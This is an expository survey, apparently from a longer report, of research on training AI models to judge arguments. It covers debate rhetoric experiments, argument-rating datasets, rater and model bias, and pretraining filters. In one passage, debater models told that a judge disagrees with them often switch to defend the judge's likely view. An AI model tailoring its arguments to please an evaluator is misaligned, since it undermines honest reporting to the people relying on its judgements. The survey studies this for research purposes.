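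Each story had one plain debate and 16 altered ones, for 68 debates in all. In each altered debate, one side used one of four devices: anchoring (arranging the case so that early information frames the rest), extra length, professional-sounding jargon, or logical fallacies. The culprit's accuser used the device in half of the altered debates, and the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. The opponent's speeches stayed the same.

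Testing rhetoric on both sides of a debate shows whether it persuades judges or confuses them. Suppose that 70% of judges name the culprit after a plain debate, and 61% do so when the debater on the wrong side uses jargon. The jargon may have persuaded some judges, or it may have confused them so that more of them guessed. When the debater accusing the culprit uses the jargon instead, accuracy should rise to about 79% if jargon persuades, but fall again if it confuses. If it persuades, accuracy averaged over both arrangements would still be about 70%, so a study that tracked only the average would miss the effect.

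Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The devices shifted their choices by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker's suspect when the first speaker used a device (66.9%) and when the second speaker did (49.7%). In the plain debates, people chose the first speaker's suspect 70.8% of the time. By that comparison, the devices helped second speakers considerably but did not help first speakers, although only 72 people judged a plain debate.

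Liu and colleagues screened the altered debates before showing them to anyone. Six models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side with the rhetorical device and none moved away. They regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed at least one model. Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect, though a debater trained to win would also keep whatever worked.

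No single device had a statistically significant effect. The four estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, and the study was too small to distinguish between them. The longer speeches also contained one more supporting reason, so part of the estimate for length may be a response to content.

Participants identified the culprit only about 51% of the time overall, and they did no better in the plain debates. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, with the culprit's accuser opening two stories and the rival's accuser opening the other two. The stories differed greatly in difficulty, so the gap may partly reflect which two were easier.

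A more hopeful finding has a similar problem. Of the participants who explained their choice, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of that difference comes from a story about a stolen diamond necklace, in which the thief's high heels had left dents in a thick carpet. There, 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence named the thief, compared with 4 of the other 16. Many of the others settled on an innocent colonel whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. Testing whether it helps to look for physical evidence would require an experiment in which some judges are told to do so.

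Noticing the rhetoric did not help people find the culprit. About 30% of those who saw an altered debate could say afterwards which side had used a rhetorical device. They chose that side less often than other participants did (48% vs. 63%) but were no more accurate (52% vs. 51%). This makes sense, because the side accusing the real culprit used the devices as often as the other side did.

### Emotional wording and the detection of fallacies

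Picking a winner combines several skills, including seeing when a conclusion doesn't follow. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested that skill separately. They took 200 short fallacious arguments of five common types, such as circular reasoning and personal attacks, and had models write four emotional versions of each. Some versions added an anecdote or an image, and others swapped neutral words for loaded ones. Three people read each of the 1,000 arguments, named the fallacy if they saw one, and rated how convincing the argument was.

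People labelled about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious and 86% of the emotional ones. Their performance at naming the right fallacy fell further, from a macro-F1 score of 0.563 to about 0.48, a relative drop of 14.5%. The emotional versions were only 0.04 of a standard deviation more convincing, and readers found most of the arguments, emotional or not, thoroughly unconvincing. The emotional wording mainly made it harder for people to say what was wrong with an argument, which would matter to a developer who wanted raters to label flaws as well as pick winners.

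Readers who reported fear or sadness were worse at naming fallacies (0.28 and 0.34) than those who felt nothing in particular (0.44), and those who reported enjoyment scored 0.53. Readers chose the emotions they reported, so the emotion may not have caused the difference. Perhaps people who miss the flaw in a frightening argument are more likely to be frightened by it.

The study included no sound arguments, so it can't show whether emotional wording makes people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, or only less inclined to call anything a fallacy. The rewriting also didn't always preserve the original faulty reasoning; it did so in 89% of cases in a preliminary check that covered more models and methods. Fallacies in real debates are longer and better hidden than these textbook examples, and an opponent may point them out.

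### Arguing for what a model believes

The premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie depends on what the debater believes as well as what is true, since a debater that sincerely accepts a false claim may defend it as well as anyone. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how belief affects persuasiveness, using moral dilemmas and other contested questions. They counted a model as believing an answer if it gave that answer consistently when they repeated and reworded the question. This left 145 questions on which all four debaters, including o3 and GPT-4o, had stable views. The models then debated one another, sometimes for their own view and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

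All four debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This appears to support the premise, but the judge may have favored those answers because it already shared the debaters' opinions, as models trained on similar text may well do. It tended to choose the same answer to a question whoever defended it, with average agreement of 78 to 86% across repeated trials.

In a separate comparison, a model's ratings of the arguments favoured different ones from the verdicts. GPT-5-chat read pairs of arguments that another model had written on the same question, one for that model's own view and one against it, without being told which was which. It generally rated the argument against the writer's view as clearer and more relevant, and as offering more evidence. The questions had no right answers, so we can't tell whether the verdicts or the ratings were nearer the truth. But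 training a model on ratings of clarity and apparent support could teach it something different from training it on wins.

Debaters allowed to pick their own side would not necessarily argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues described to a model a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, the model often chose to defend the judge's likely view. Models that knew nothing about the judge rarely argued against their own view.

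## Choosing debates and rating their arguments

Training a model to judge arguments requires many arguments that people have already judged. Debate sites, tournaments and courts have been producing verdicts for years, but these verdicts record very different things.

| Source | Who decides | What the verdict records |
|---|---|---|
| Online debate sites | Readers who vote | Which debater they found more convincing |
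| ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum | The person who posted the opinion | Whether a reply changed that person's mind |
| Crowd ratings | Paid annotators | Whether they would recommend the argument for a speech |
| Debating tournaments | Trained judges | Which team argued best under the competition's rules |
| Debaters' evidence files | Nobody | Nothing, except that a debater found the evidence useful |
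| Courts, Wikipedia discussions, systematic reviews | A judge, an editor or a research team | A decision and the reasons for it |

### Votes, changed minds and crowd ratings

On one debate site that several studies have used, readers vote on who made the more convincing arguments, who behaved better, who used reliable sources, and who had better spelling and grammar. The vote on sources gives some information about the evidence, but researchers have mostly ignored it. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) followed earlier work in using only the vote on convincing arguments, and only for debates with a margin of more than two votes. These debates drew about seven to ten votes each. The side opposing the motion spoke last in 78% of them, so if readers favour whoever speaks last, a model trained on their votes could learn to favour opponents of motions.

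On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. A delta is probably harder to win than a vote, because the person awarding it has to admit they were wrong. But it shows only that an argument persuaded one person, and a reply without a delta may be a good argument that the poster never read.

Much of the text on debate sites is unusable. Syed, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Informative Conclusions for Argumentative Texts*, started with 387,606 samples from args.me, a collection drawn from four debate sites, and kept 23,448. They dropped one site, debate.org, after finding that some of its arguments were spam, sarcasm or personal attacks, or made no sense without the previous turn. Because they wanted to train models to write informative conclusions, they also removed every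 argument against a conclusion and every argument whose conclusion only repeated the topic. They don't report how much each step removed, so the share of good arguments could be higher than the 6% they kept. Someone training a judge would need to keep the opposing arguments.

Crowd ratings are cleaner because researchers choose the question that raters answer. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected 30,497 arguments of at most 210 characters on 71 topics for *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. For each argument, ten annotators said whether they would recommend that a friend use it unchanged in a speech, regardless of their own opinion on the topic. The annotators agreed well about which side an argument was on (average kappa of 0.83) but hardly at all about its quality (0.12).

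Combining ten answers removes some of the noise. When Gretz and colleagues split each argument's annotators into two groups of five, the groups' scores correlated at 0.42. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, scores from ten annotators would correlate at about 0.59 with scores from another ten.

Large differences in score were also more reliable than small ones. Annotators who compared two arguments directly preferred the higher-scoring one in 66% of pairs whose scores differed by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 90% of pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 to 0.75. These figures exclude pairs that divided the annotators. A developer could therefore train only on pairs with large score differences, but the training data would then contain no close comparisons.

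Even with more annotators, the scores would reflect what people think would work in a speech, because that is what the annotators were asked. One argument for banning payday loans, which got a perfect score, was in full "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt". It gives no evidence for this claim, which may be true. An ungrammatical argument for subsidising student loans scored 0.05.

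Three experts later rated 100 of the arguments on ten dimensions from the 2017 taxonomy. The highest-scoring fifth differed most from the lowest in global relevance (by 0.72 on a three-point scale) and in effectiveness, or how well an argument persuades (by 0.64). Gretz and colleagues left out emotional appeal, credibility, arrangement and appropriateness, so the comparison can't show how much those mattered.

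### Competition judges

Tournament judges have more training than crowdworkers and hear both sides. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 32 tournament debates with official scores for all 256 speeches. The four teams in each debate get 15 minutes to prepare without the internet. The judges assess speeches as an ordinary intelligent voter would, and discount specialised concepts unless the speaker explains them. Their verdicts are probably a better guide to coherence than a crowd's, but nobody in the room can look anything up, so a team can win with a plausible falsehood.

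Tiwari and colleagues gave the transcripts and the official judging manual to GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all now old models. The models came within five points of a speech's official score only about 70% of the time. That is a poor result because the scores vary little, with a standard deviation of 2.69. Giving every speech the average score would come within five points at least 71% of the time, and about 94% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. The models may have been at a disadvantage, since the judges heard the speeches and may have responded partly to delivery.

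Other collections are smaller or narrower. VivesDebate contains 29 debates from a Catalan tournament, with scores for each side on three dimensions, but all 29 are on the same motion, about legalising surrogacy, so a model could do well by learning about that topic. According to *Debatrix* (2024), an earlier study tested its automatic judge on only six of these debates, and random guessing would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. *DEBISS* (2026) has only 16 spoken debates, but five experienced debaters with linguistics degrees evaluated every one and took notes. Notes are useful for training because they can show why a judge preferred one side.

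### Evidence that nobody has judged

The files that American school and college debaters share with one another contain far more material than any source above. *OpenDebateEvidence* (Roush, Shabazz and colleagues, 2024) gathered more than 3.5 million documents from them. Each document is a "card" with an extract from a source, a citation, markings that show which words to read aloud, and a "tag", the debater's short summary of what the extract proves. Most of the cards come from policy debate, in which the quality and quantity of evidence often decide the winner and delivery matters less.

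Nobody has rated the cards, which limits their use for teaching a model to weigh evidence. Debaters often write the tag first and then look for a source that fits it, so a card can quote its source accurately and still leave out everything that counts against the claim. Some cards also contain words that a debater added to the source's text.

Competitive debate also rewards things other than evidence. At the highest level, it has increasingly favoured teams that cite certain schools of philosophy, including postmodernism, the Frankfurt School and critical race theory. Left-wing thinkers therefore dominate this part of the collection, and right-wing ones are mostly missing. The records include how often debaters reused each card. Frequent reuse may indicate quality, but it could equally reflect the popularity of these schools.

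Roush and colleagues trained models to summarise and classify the cards, not to judge them. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 raised the word overlap between its summaries and the debaters' tags from 33.8% to 37.2%. Because the tags are deliberately one-sided, a model that learns to match them learns to argue for one side. The cards could be more useful for training a model to check whether an extract supports its tag, but someone would first have to label which extracts do.

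### Decisions with written reasons

A vote only names a winner. Written reasons can also show which argument settled the question and why the losing one failed.

Court judgments usually set out and answer both sides' main arguments, but they decide a legal question. An acquittal means that the prosecution did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not that the defendant was shown to be innocent. Judges may also have to exclude relevant evidence or follow a precedent that they think is mistaken. Able judges often disagree, as they did in all 15 appeals that Suttle and Lillis used.

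On Wikipedia, volunteers argue about matters such as whether to delete an article, and an editor who took no part usually closes the discussion. Under the site's guidance, that editor should weigh the arguments in light of its policies instead of counting votes. The result is a large public record of decisions that are supposed to follow the better argument. However, many closing statements give little or no explanation, and the policies are specific to an encyclopedia. For example, an argument that an article's subject is important can fail because too few independent sources have written about the subject.

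Systematic reviews come closest to a verdict on the evidence. Reviewers search for all the studies on a question using a method they set in advance, check each study for bias, and often grade how certain the overall finding is. Under GRADE, a widely used scheme, they lower the grade for problems such as inconsistent results, imprecise estimates and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. But reviews rarely contain two sides arguing, so a developer would have to find or write arguments on the same question and check them against the review. This would work only for empirical questions.

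No published experiment seems to compare judges trained on these different kinds of verdict, so the choice between them currently depends on considerations like these.

### Rating arguments without an answer key

Many questions have no accepted answer. Philosophers still disagree about whether people have free will, but they can often agree that a particular argument about it fails. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) presents 951 critiques of 442 texts, called positions, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, AI safety and politics. Raters judge how well a critique works against its position, and usually don't have to decide whether the position is true. They score seven items from 0 to 1.

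| Item | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out exactly what the critique means? |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument? |
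| Single issue | Does the critique stick to one objection? |
| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Several detailed rules keep rhetoric out of the scores. Strength depends on the reasons a critique gives, so it is the same whether the critic writes that a claim "is wrong" or "may not hold". Clarity means precision, so a dense proof can score 1 even if it is hard to follow. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers correctness but normally leaves strength unchanged. An appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, adds no strength. This rule suits philosophy better than factual questions, where expert opinion can be good evidence.

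Raters multiply a critique's strength by its centrality to work out how much it damages the position. If a critique half refutes a claim, and half of the position depends on that claim, the critique refutes a quarter of the position. The rubric illustrates centrality with a position that gives X and Y independent 50% chances of being true. The position also holds that Z is true if either of them is, so Z has a 75% chance. If X turns out to be false, the chance of Z falls to 50%, a third lower, so an attack on X has a centrality of about one third.

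Multiplying centrality by strength also removes some disagreements that don't matter. One position favours approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because it frees them from voting strategically. According to one critique, they would often still have to vote strategically. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost the same (0.34 and 0.32), and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. Raters start from this product when they set the overall score, then adjust for insight, clarity, errors and irrelevant material.

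A critique can fail even if it is clear, concise and aimed at the right target. Many philosophers hold that descriptive facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. One position in the dataset is meant as a counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought".

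Three experts gave this critique full marks for centrality and clarity and found no dead weight in it, but scored it 0, 0 and 0.05 overall. The first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and it could be true whatever Bertie ought to do. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to. Another critique made this point and scored 0.95, 1 and 1.

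Claude Opus 4 rated the failed critique 0.9. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the premise describes a belief, but then called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy and praised the critique as devastating. The model may have accepted the critique because it resembles a standard objection that is often correct. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a conclusion without much thought. Showing models a few worked examples made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these mistakes.

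### Measuring a model's errors

Comparing a model's scores directly with the experts' can be misleading. Only a few of the best models had a lower mean squared error on the overall score than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of a little over 0.3. Cooper and colleagues therefore also use a weighted pairwise ranking error, which checks whether a model puts critiques of the same position in the right order.

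The calculation assigns a penalty to each pair of critiques of a position. The penalty is zero if the model scores the two critiques in the same order as the human rater, the difference between the two human scores if it reverses the order, and half that difference if it scores them equally. The error for a position is the average penalty over its pairs, and the final figure is the average error over all positions.

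Suppose a person scores three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model scores them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.2. The model wrongly ranks the second critique above the first, which adds a penalty of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. It orders the other two pairs correctly, so its error is 0.5 / 3 = 0.167.

Across the dataset, random scores had an error of 0.173. GPT-5, the best model tested, had an error of 0.080, while GPT-4o was much closer to chance at 0.146. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.167 in the example, because the error depends on how far apart the human scores are. Guessing gets each comparison wrong half the time, so its average error on the example's three critiques would be (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.267. Across the dataset, GPT-5 got roughly 23% of comparisons wrong when weighted by the difference in human scores, compared with 50% for guessing.

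Cooper and colleagues compared ten models with and without a longer period of reasoning before the answer, and found that the extra reasoning hardly helped. Six models did better with it, three did worse and one did the same, and most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

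These scores may also overstate how well the models judge arguments. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and those are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising each critique's style, and training on the ratings could teach it to do this.

### When raters disagree

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and most of them have no other rating, so the dataset largely reflects one person's standards. To see whether others would agree, six people independently rated some or all of a random set of 52 critiques. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. They were to change a score only if someone gave them a reason to, and the dataset keeps the original scores.

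Cooper and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the differences across the rubric items, with extra weight on the overall score. The raters' initial scores were 0.081 to 0.127 away from the final group average, and their final scores were 0.058 to 0.069 away. GPT-5's scores were 0.169 away. The comparison favours the human raters, because their own scores are part of the average. Emery Cooper also rechecked most of the scores before the discussion, which reduced the distance from 0.123 to 0.077. Asking raters to recheck their own scores may therefore improve them with little effort.

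Many of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a refutation. Discussion resolved nearly all of them. Raters with opposite views about one critique's conclusion still agreed closely on how strong the critique was, which supports the idea that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions.

Appeals to intuition were harder to rate. One position holds that only active interference by other people can make someone less free, so a lack of money never does. According to one critique, it would be strange to say that someone born without legs is free to walk but someone whose government removed their legs at birth is not. Four raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

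Another disagreement was about what a position already takes into account. One position proposes making every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique objects that people have a right to choose where they live. Anyone proposing such a policy has presumably thought of that objection, so the critique may add nothing. Its scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

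Carefully rating a short position and critique took about 5 to 15 minutes, so rating all 951 critiques once would take roughly 80 to 240 hours even if they were all short. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group of raters might have disagreed more.

### Raters' prior opinions

People tend to rate an argument higher when they already agree with its conclusion. Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, describes three experiments on this by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, published in *Cognition*. Participants rated arguments about political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. The good arguments gave statistical or causal evidence, and the bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or appeals to popularity. Participants rated the good arguments higher, but agreeing with the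 conclusion affected ratings about three times as much as argument quality did. The ratio depends on the materials, since a wider gap in quality between the good and bad arguments would probably have affected ratings more.

Some of this could be reasonable, because someone with good grounds for rejecting a conclusion also has grounds to suspect the premises. The third experiment makes that explanation less likely. Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote arguments with contradictory evidence, using essentially the same sentences in a different order to reach a left-wing or a right-wing conclusion. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each preferred the version that matched their politics. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when 840 British adults rated arguments about immigration.

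Uneven scrutiny may be part of the cause. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) reports two experiments in which people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and searched harder for ways to refute them. A rater with this bias could give an accurate list of flaws that is still misleading, because they searched less hard for flaws in the arguments they agreed with.

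A developer can reduce this error by asking raters for their own opinions and giving equal weight to each side. Raters can state their opinions before or after rating the arguments, since the order made no apparent difference in the second *Cognition* experiment. Suppose that supporters of a conclusion give an argument 7 out of 10 and opponents give it 3. A panel of eight supporters and two opponents would give it an average of 6.2, while equal weighting gives 5. Equal weighting doesn't help if all the raters share an opinion, and it can make the scores worse if one side is better informed.

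Using models as raters avoids the cost of human raters, but a model's own opinions may still influence its ratings. Ocampo and colleagues found that no more than 7.75% of their models' choices varied across three runs, but a model with a fixed opinion could be just as consistent.

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for this fault by asking them to rate the persuasiveness of claims and arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, the claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1, and the opposite claim scored 6. People gave both a 1, because neither includes any reasons. Telling the models to judge only the rhetoric did not remove the bias on harmful claims or misinformation. In 88% of the failures, the model noted that the claim lacked evidence but still gave it a high score.

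A model that judges on the merits should mark down a false premise, so preferring the true side is not always a fault. In another of the tests, two debaters gave speeches with the same structure and the models favoured the one who was right, which could be good judgement. Giving a high score to an assertion with no argument is a fault, because the model is rating the conclusion instead. A model that does this would be least useful as a judge on questions where its own belief is wrong.

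To show that training can cause the bias, Zahraei and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on 1,002 documents praising an invented person called Dr. Soriel Anvik. The model's rating of the unsupported claim that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of a strong argument against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. These were extreme cases, and the average shifts were only a little over one point. Fine-tuning on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. The training was unusually heavy, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and up to 500 through the critical ones. Even so, if a developer fine-tunes a model on one side's literature and then has it rate arguments on the same subject, its ratings may favour that side.

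## Separating evidence from rhetoric in large text collections

Debate sites and tournaments supply thousands of arguments, but the collections that developers use for pretraining contain billions of documents. Some, such as court judgments and research papers, contain careful arguments. Many more are advertisements, product pages and unsupported opinions. Anyone who wants to train a model on well-supported arguments therefore needs a program to find them. Researchers have built tools that score a text's vocabulary, label it on many properties, or compare its wording with other ways of presenting the same results. None of these tools checks whether an argument is sound, but each could help find well-supported ones.

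### Scoring the language of evidence

The Evidence-Minus-Intuition (EMI) score measures how much a text uses the language of evidence rather than of belief and feeling. Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues (2024) developed it for *Computational analysis of US Congressional speeches*, a study of 8 million speeches from 1879 to 2022.

The researchers started with two lists of words. The evidence list has 49 entries, including "data", "proof", "examine" and "statistics". The intuition list has 35, including "believe", "guess", "gut" and "common sense". Crowdworkers rated how well each word represented evidence and intuition, and the researchers kept only the words that clearly fitted one better than the other.

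Counting these words would miss a speech that cites "surveys" or "figures", which are not on the list. The researchers therefore used word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, here a list of 300 numbers. A program called Word2Vec sets the numbers by learning to predict words from their neighbours, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors of the 49 evidence words to get one vector for evidence, and those of the 35 intuition words to get one for intuition. The vector for a speech is the average of its word vectors, leaving out words like "the" and "of".

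The next step is to compare the speech with each idea using cosine similarity, which for two vectors u and v is u·v / (|u| |v|). The numerator is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose each vector has two numbers instead of 300, with evidence at (1, 0), intuition at (0, 1) and a speech at (4, 3). The speech's vector has a length of 5, so its similarity to evidence is 4/5 = 0.8 and its similarity to intuition is 3/5 = 0.6.

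Aroyehun and colleagues adjust both similarities before subtracting one from the other. They first correct for text length by subtracting the average similarity of texts of about the same length. They then standardise both similarities, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the collection. If the average speech in the example had similarities of 0.7 to evidence and 0.5 to intuition, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, the speech would be one standard deviation above average on both. Its EMI score would be 1 − 1 = 0, even though the speech is more similar to evidence than to intuition. A score of 0 therefore means that a text has a typical balance for its collection, and the same text could score differently in another collection.

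Aroyehun, Lewandowsky and Garcia (2026), in *Epistemic orientation in parliamentary discourse is associated with deliberative democracy*, adapted the score to several languages and applied it to 15 million passages from the parliaments of six countries. They replaced the long lists with 15 terms for each idea, each with a dictionary definition, and used a newer embedding model that represents words in context. They also had three small open-weight models rate each passage from 0 to 4 for evidence-based language and, separately, for evidence-free language. The final score is the average of two standardised differences, one from the embeddings and one from the models' ratings.

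### How well the score matches human ratings

To test the original score, the researchers had 156 people rate 592 short extracts from the Congressional speeches on one scale for evidence and another for intuition. An extract counted as evidence-based if its average evidence rating was higher than its average intuition rating. The researchers then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen evidence-based extract scores higher than a randomly chosen intuition-based one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

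The original score had an AUC of 0.791 and the 2026 version 0.825, a statistically significant difference that means the newer version puts three or four more pairs in every hundred in the right order. The original score's AUC varied between decades, from 0.60 for the decade starting in 1889 to 0.94 for the one starting in 1989, although the researchers tested only about 40 extracts from each.

The score did less well in German. In *German parties shifted towards intuition-based rhetoric after the far right's parliamentary breakthrough*, Saleth, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) translated the original word lists and applied them to tweets and parliamentary speeches. On 1,300 short passages from the speeches, the AUC was 0.72. They also tested each half of the score separately against whether most raters judged a passage to be evidence-based or intuition-based, and the AUC was 0.68 for intuition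 but only 0.59 for evidence. This suggests that the score mainly detects the language of belief, which is a serious weakness for anyone looking for evidence.

The German raters also disagreed a lot. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, single ratings of a passage scored 0.14 for evidence and 0.16 for intuition, and averages over several raters scored 0.62 and 0.65. Saleth and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only about averages over many texts.

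Researchers have mostly used the score to calculate such averages. In Congress, the average peaked in the mid-1970s and has since fallen to its lowest level on record. Both parties followed much the same path. In the version they published in 2025, Aroyehun, Simchon and colleagues report that the trend looked very similar when they gave every topic equal weight. Sessions with higher scores tended to pass more major legislation. In the German parliament, the average fell from 0.205 in 2015–2019 to −0.147 in 2020–2025.

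Random errors in individual scores largely cancel out when a study averages thousands of speeches, but not when a training data filter has to accept or reject each document separately.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

Aroyehun and colleagues say they measure how politicians express the pursuit of truth, not whether their statements are true. They instruct the three rating models to consider only the language of the passage and no outside information. An invented statistic can therefore score as well as a real one.

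The first section's plain letter about the roundabout contains none of the 49 evidence words, although it gives crash figures and a comparison with six other crossroads. The sentence "The facts are known, the research is clear, and every expert accepts the truth" contains four of them, and someone with no evidence could write it. The plain letter might still get a decent score from the embeddings, since crash figures probably occur in speeches about data, but the empty sentence would also score well.

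Some of the researchers' own examples show the same problem. In one high-scoring speech from Congress, a senator only asks a colleague to repeat how he had tabulated a comparison. In one of the German passages with the highest intuition scores, a speaker criticises an opponent for arguing superficially and ignoring the facts. In another, the speaker complains that people come to believe a claim if they hear it often enough, whatever the facts.

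The word lists help explain these results. The English intuition list includes "wrong", "doubt", "mistaken" and "lie", which people use to criticise bad arguments. A filter based on the score would therefore tend to discard rebuttals, which a model learning to judge arguments needs in its training data. Such words are also hard to classify. "Incorrect" and "forged" are on the German evidence list, while "wrong" and "fake" are on the English intuition list.

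The score may also select by type of writing. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts*, an earlier study that used similar word lists, found that the language of belief prevailed in *New York Times* opinion pieces and the language of fact in the paper's science section. This was a sensible check of the lists, but a newspaper's opinion pages contain most of its arguments, so a filter that favoured the language of fact would remove many of them.

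The same study compared politicians' language with the reliability of the news sources they shared on Twitter. Republicans who used more of the language of belief tended to share less reliable sources, but Democrats showed little or no such tendency. How well a text's style predicts its reliability therefore depends on who wrote it.

The EMI score may be more useful for balancing a training set than for selecting one. Suppose a developer already has arguments that people have rated as well or badly supported. If the well-supported arguments have much higher EMI scores, a model could learn to predict the ratings from the arguments' vocabulary. The developer could remove examples until the two groups had similar scores, so that the model would have to find another way to tell them apart.

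### Labelling documents on many properties

Developers commonly filter pretraining text with a single quality score, and even a filter this crude can make a large difference to what a model learns. A well-known example is FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages released in 2024. Its developers had a large model rate a sample of pages for educational value, trained a small classifier to predict the ratings, and kept the pages that scored above a threshold. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) report in *propella-1* that training on FineWeb-Edu gave the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as training on about eight times as much text from the next-best open collection.

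But a single score also favours some topics over others. FineWeb-Edu kept disproportionately many pages about education, history and science, and removed many about entertainment, business and travel. A close legal analysis may be well reasoned but not written to teach, so it could get a low score for educational value. Another common filter favours text that resembles Wikipedia, and fluent nonsense can pass it. Text filtered in these ways might give a judge few arguments about business to learn from, and many well-written pages that make no argument.

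Idahl and colleagues instead label each document on 18 separate properties. They wrote a manual of about 8,000 words that defines every label and had several leading models apply it to a varied sample of documents. They then fine-tuned three small models, called propella-1, to reproduce the labels in 57 languages. The largest, with 4 billion parameters, labels 27 documents a second on one H100 chip. Idahl and colleagues have released labels for just over three billion documents, which would take one such chip about three and a half years at that rate.

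Several of the properties bear on argument, but none records whether a document's claims are supported.

| Property | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning indicators | Depth of reasoning, from none to analytical | Whether the reasoning is valid |
| Content type | Purpose of the text, such as analysis, opinion or review | Whether it serves that purpose well |
| Commercial bias | Influence of commercial interests, from none to pure marketing | Political and personal bias |
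| Technical content | Whether the text relies on data, mathematics or scientific research | Whether the data support the conclusion |
| Information density | How much of the text is padding or repetition | Whether the information is true |
| Content quality | Writing, presentation and substance combined | How good the substance is by itself |

The label for reasoning comes closest to what a developer would want. To get the highest level, a document needs a proof or an argument with several steps and intermediate claims. The manual suggests looking for words like "because", "therefore" and "hence", and treats five or more per thousand tokens as a sign of at least explanatory reasoning, though an invalid argument can contain just as many.

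The commercial bias label depends partly on whether a document mentions alternatives and drawbacks, which is similar to whether an argument addresses objections. But the label covers only commercial interests, so a one-sided political essay could still get the best rating.

Content quality is the riskiest of these labels for this purpose. The description of its top level includes varied sentences, an engaging style and rich vocabulary, so a developer who selected text by this label would partly be selecting for eloquence.

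Because the labels are separate, a developer can leave out the one for writing quality. A filter could require complete documents with analytical reasoning, dense information and little or no commercial bias. It would probably select many court judgments and research reports, but it could also let in an elaborate conspiracy theory.

Nobody has shown how often people would agree with these labels. Idahl and colleagues tested propella-1 on 3,000 documents by comparing its labels with those of Gemini 3 Pro, a much larger model. The 4-billion-parameter version averaged 0.779 across several measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. If both models labeled text as carefully reasoned because its tone was formal, this test wouldn't reveal the error. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge the risk of shared errors.

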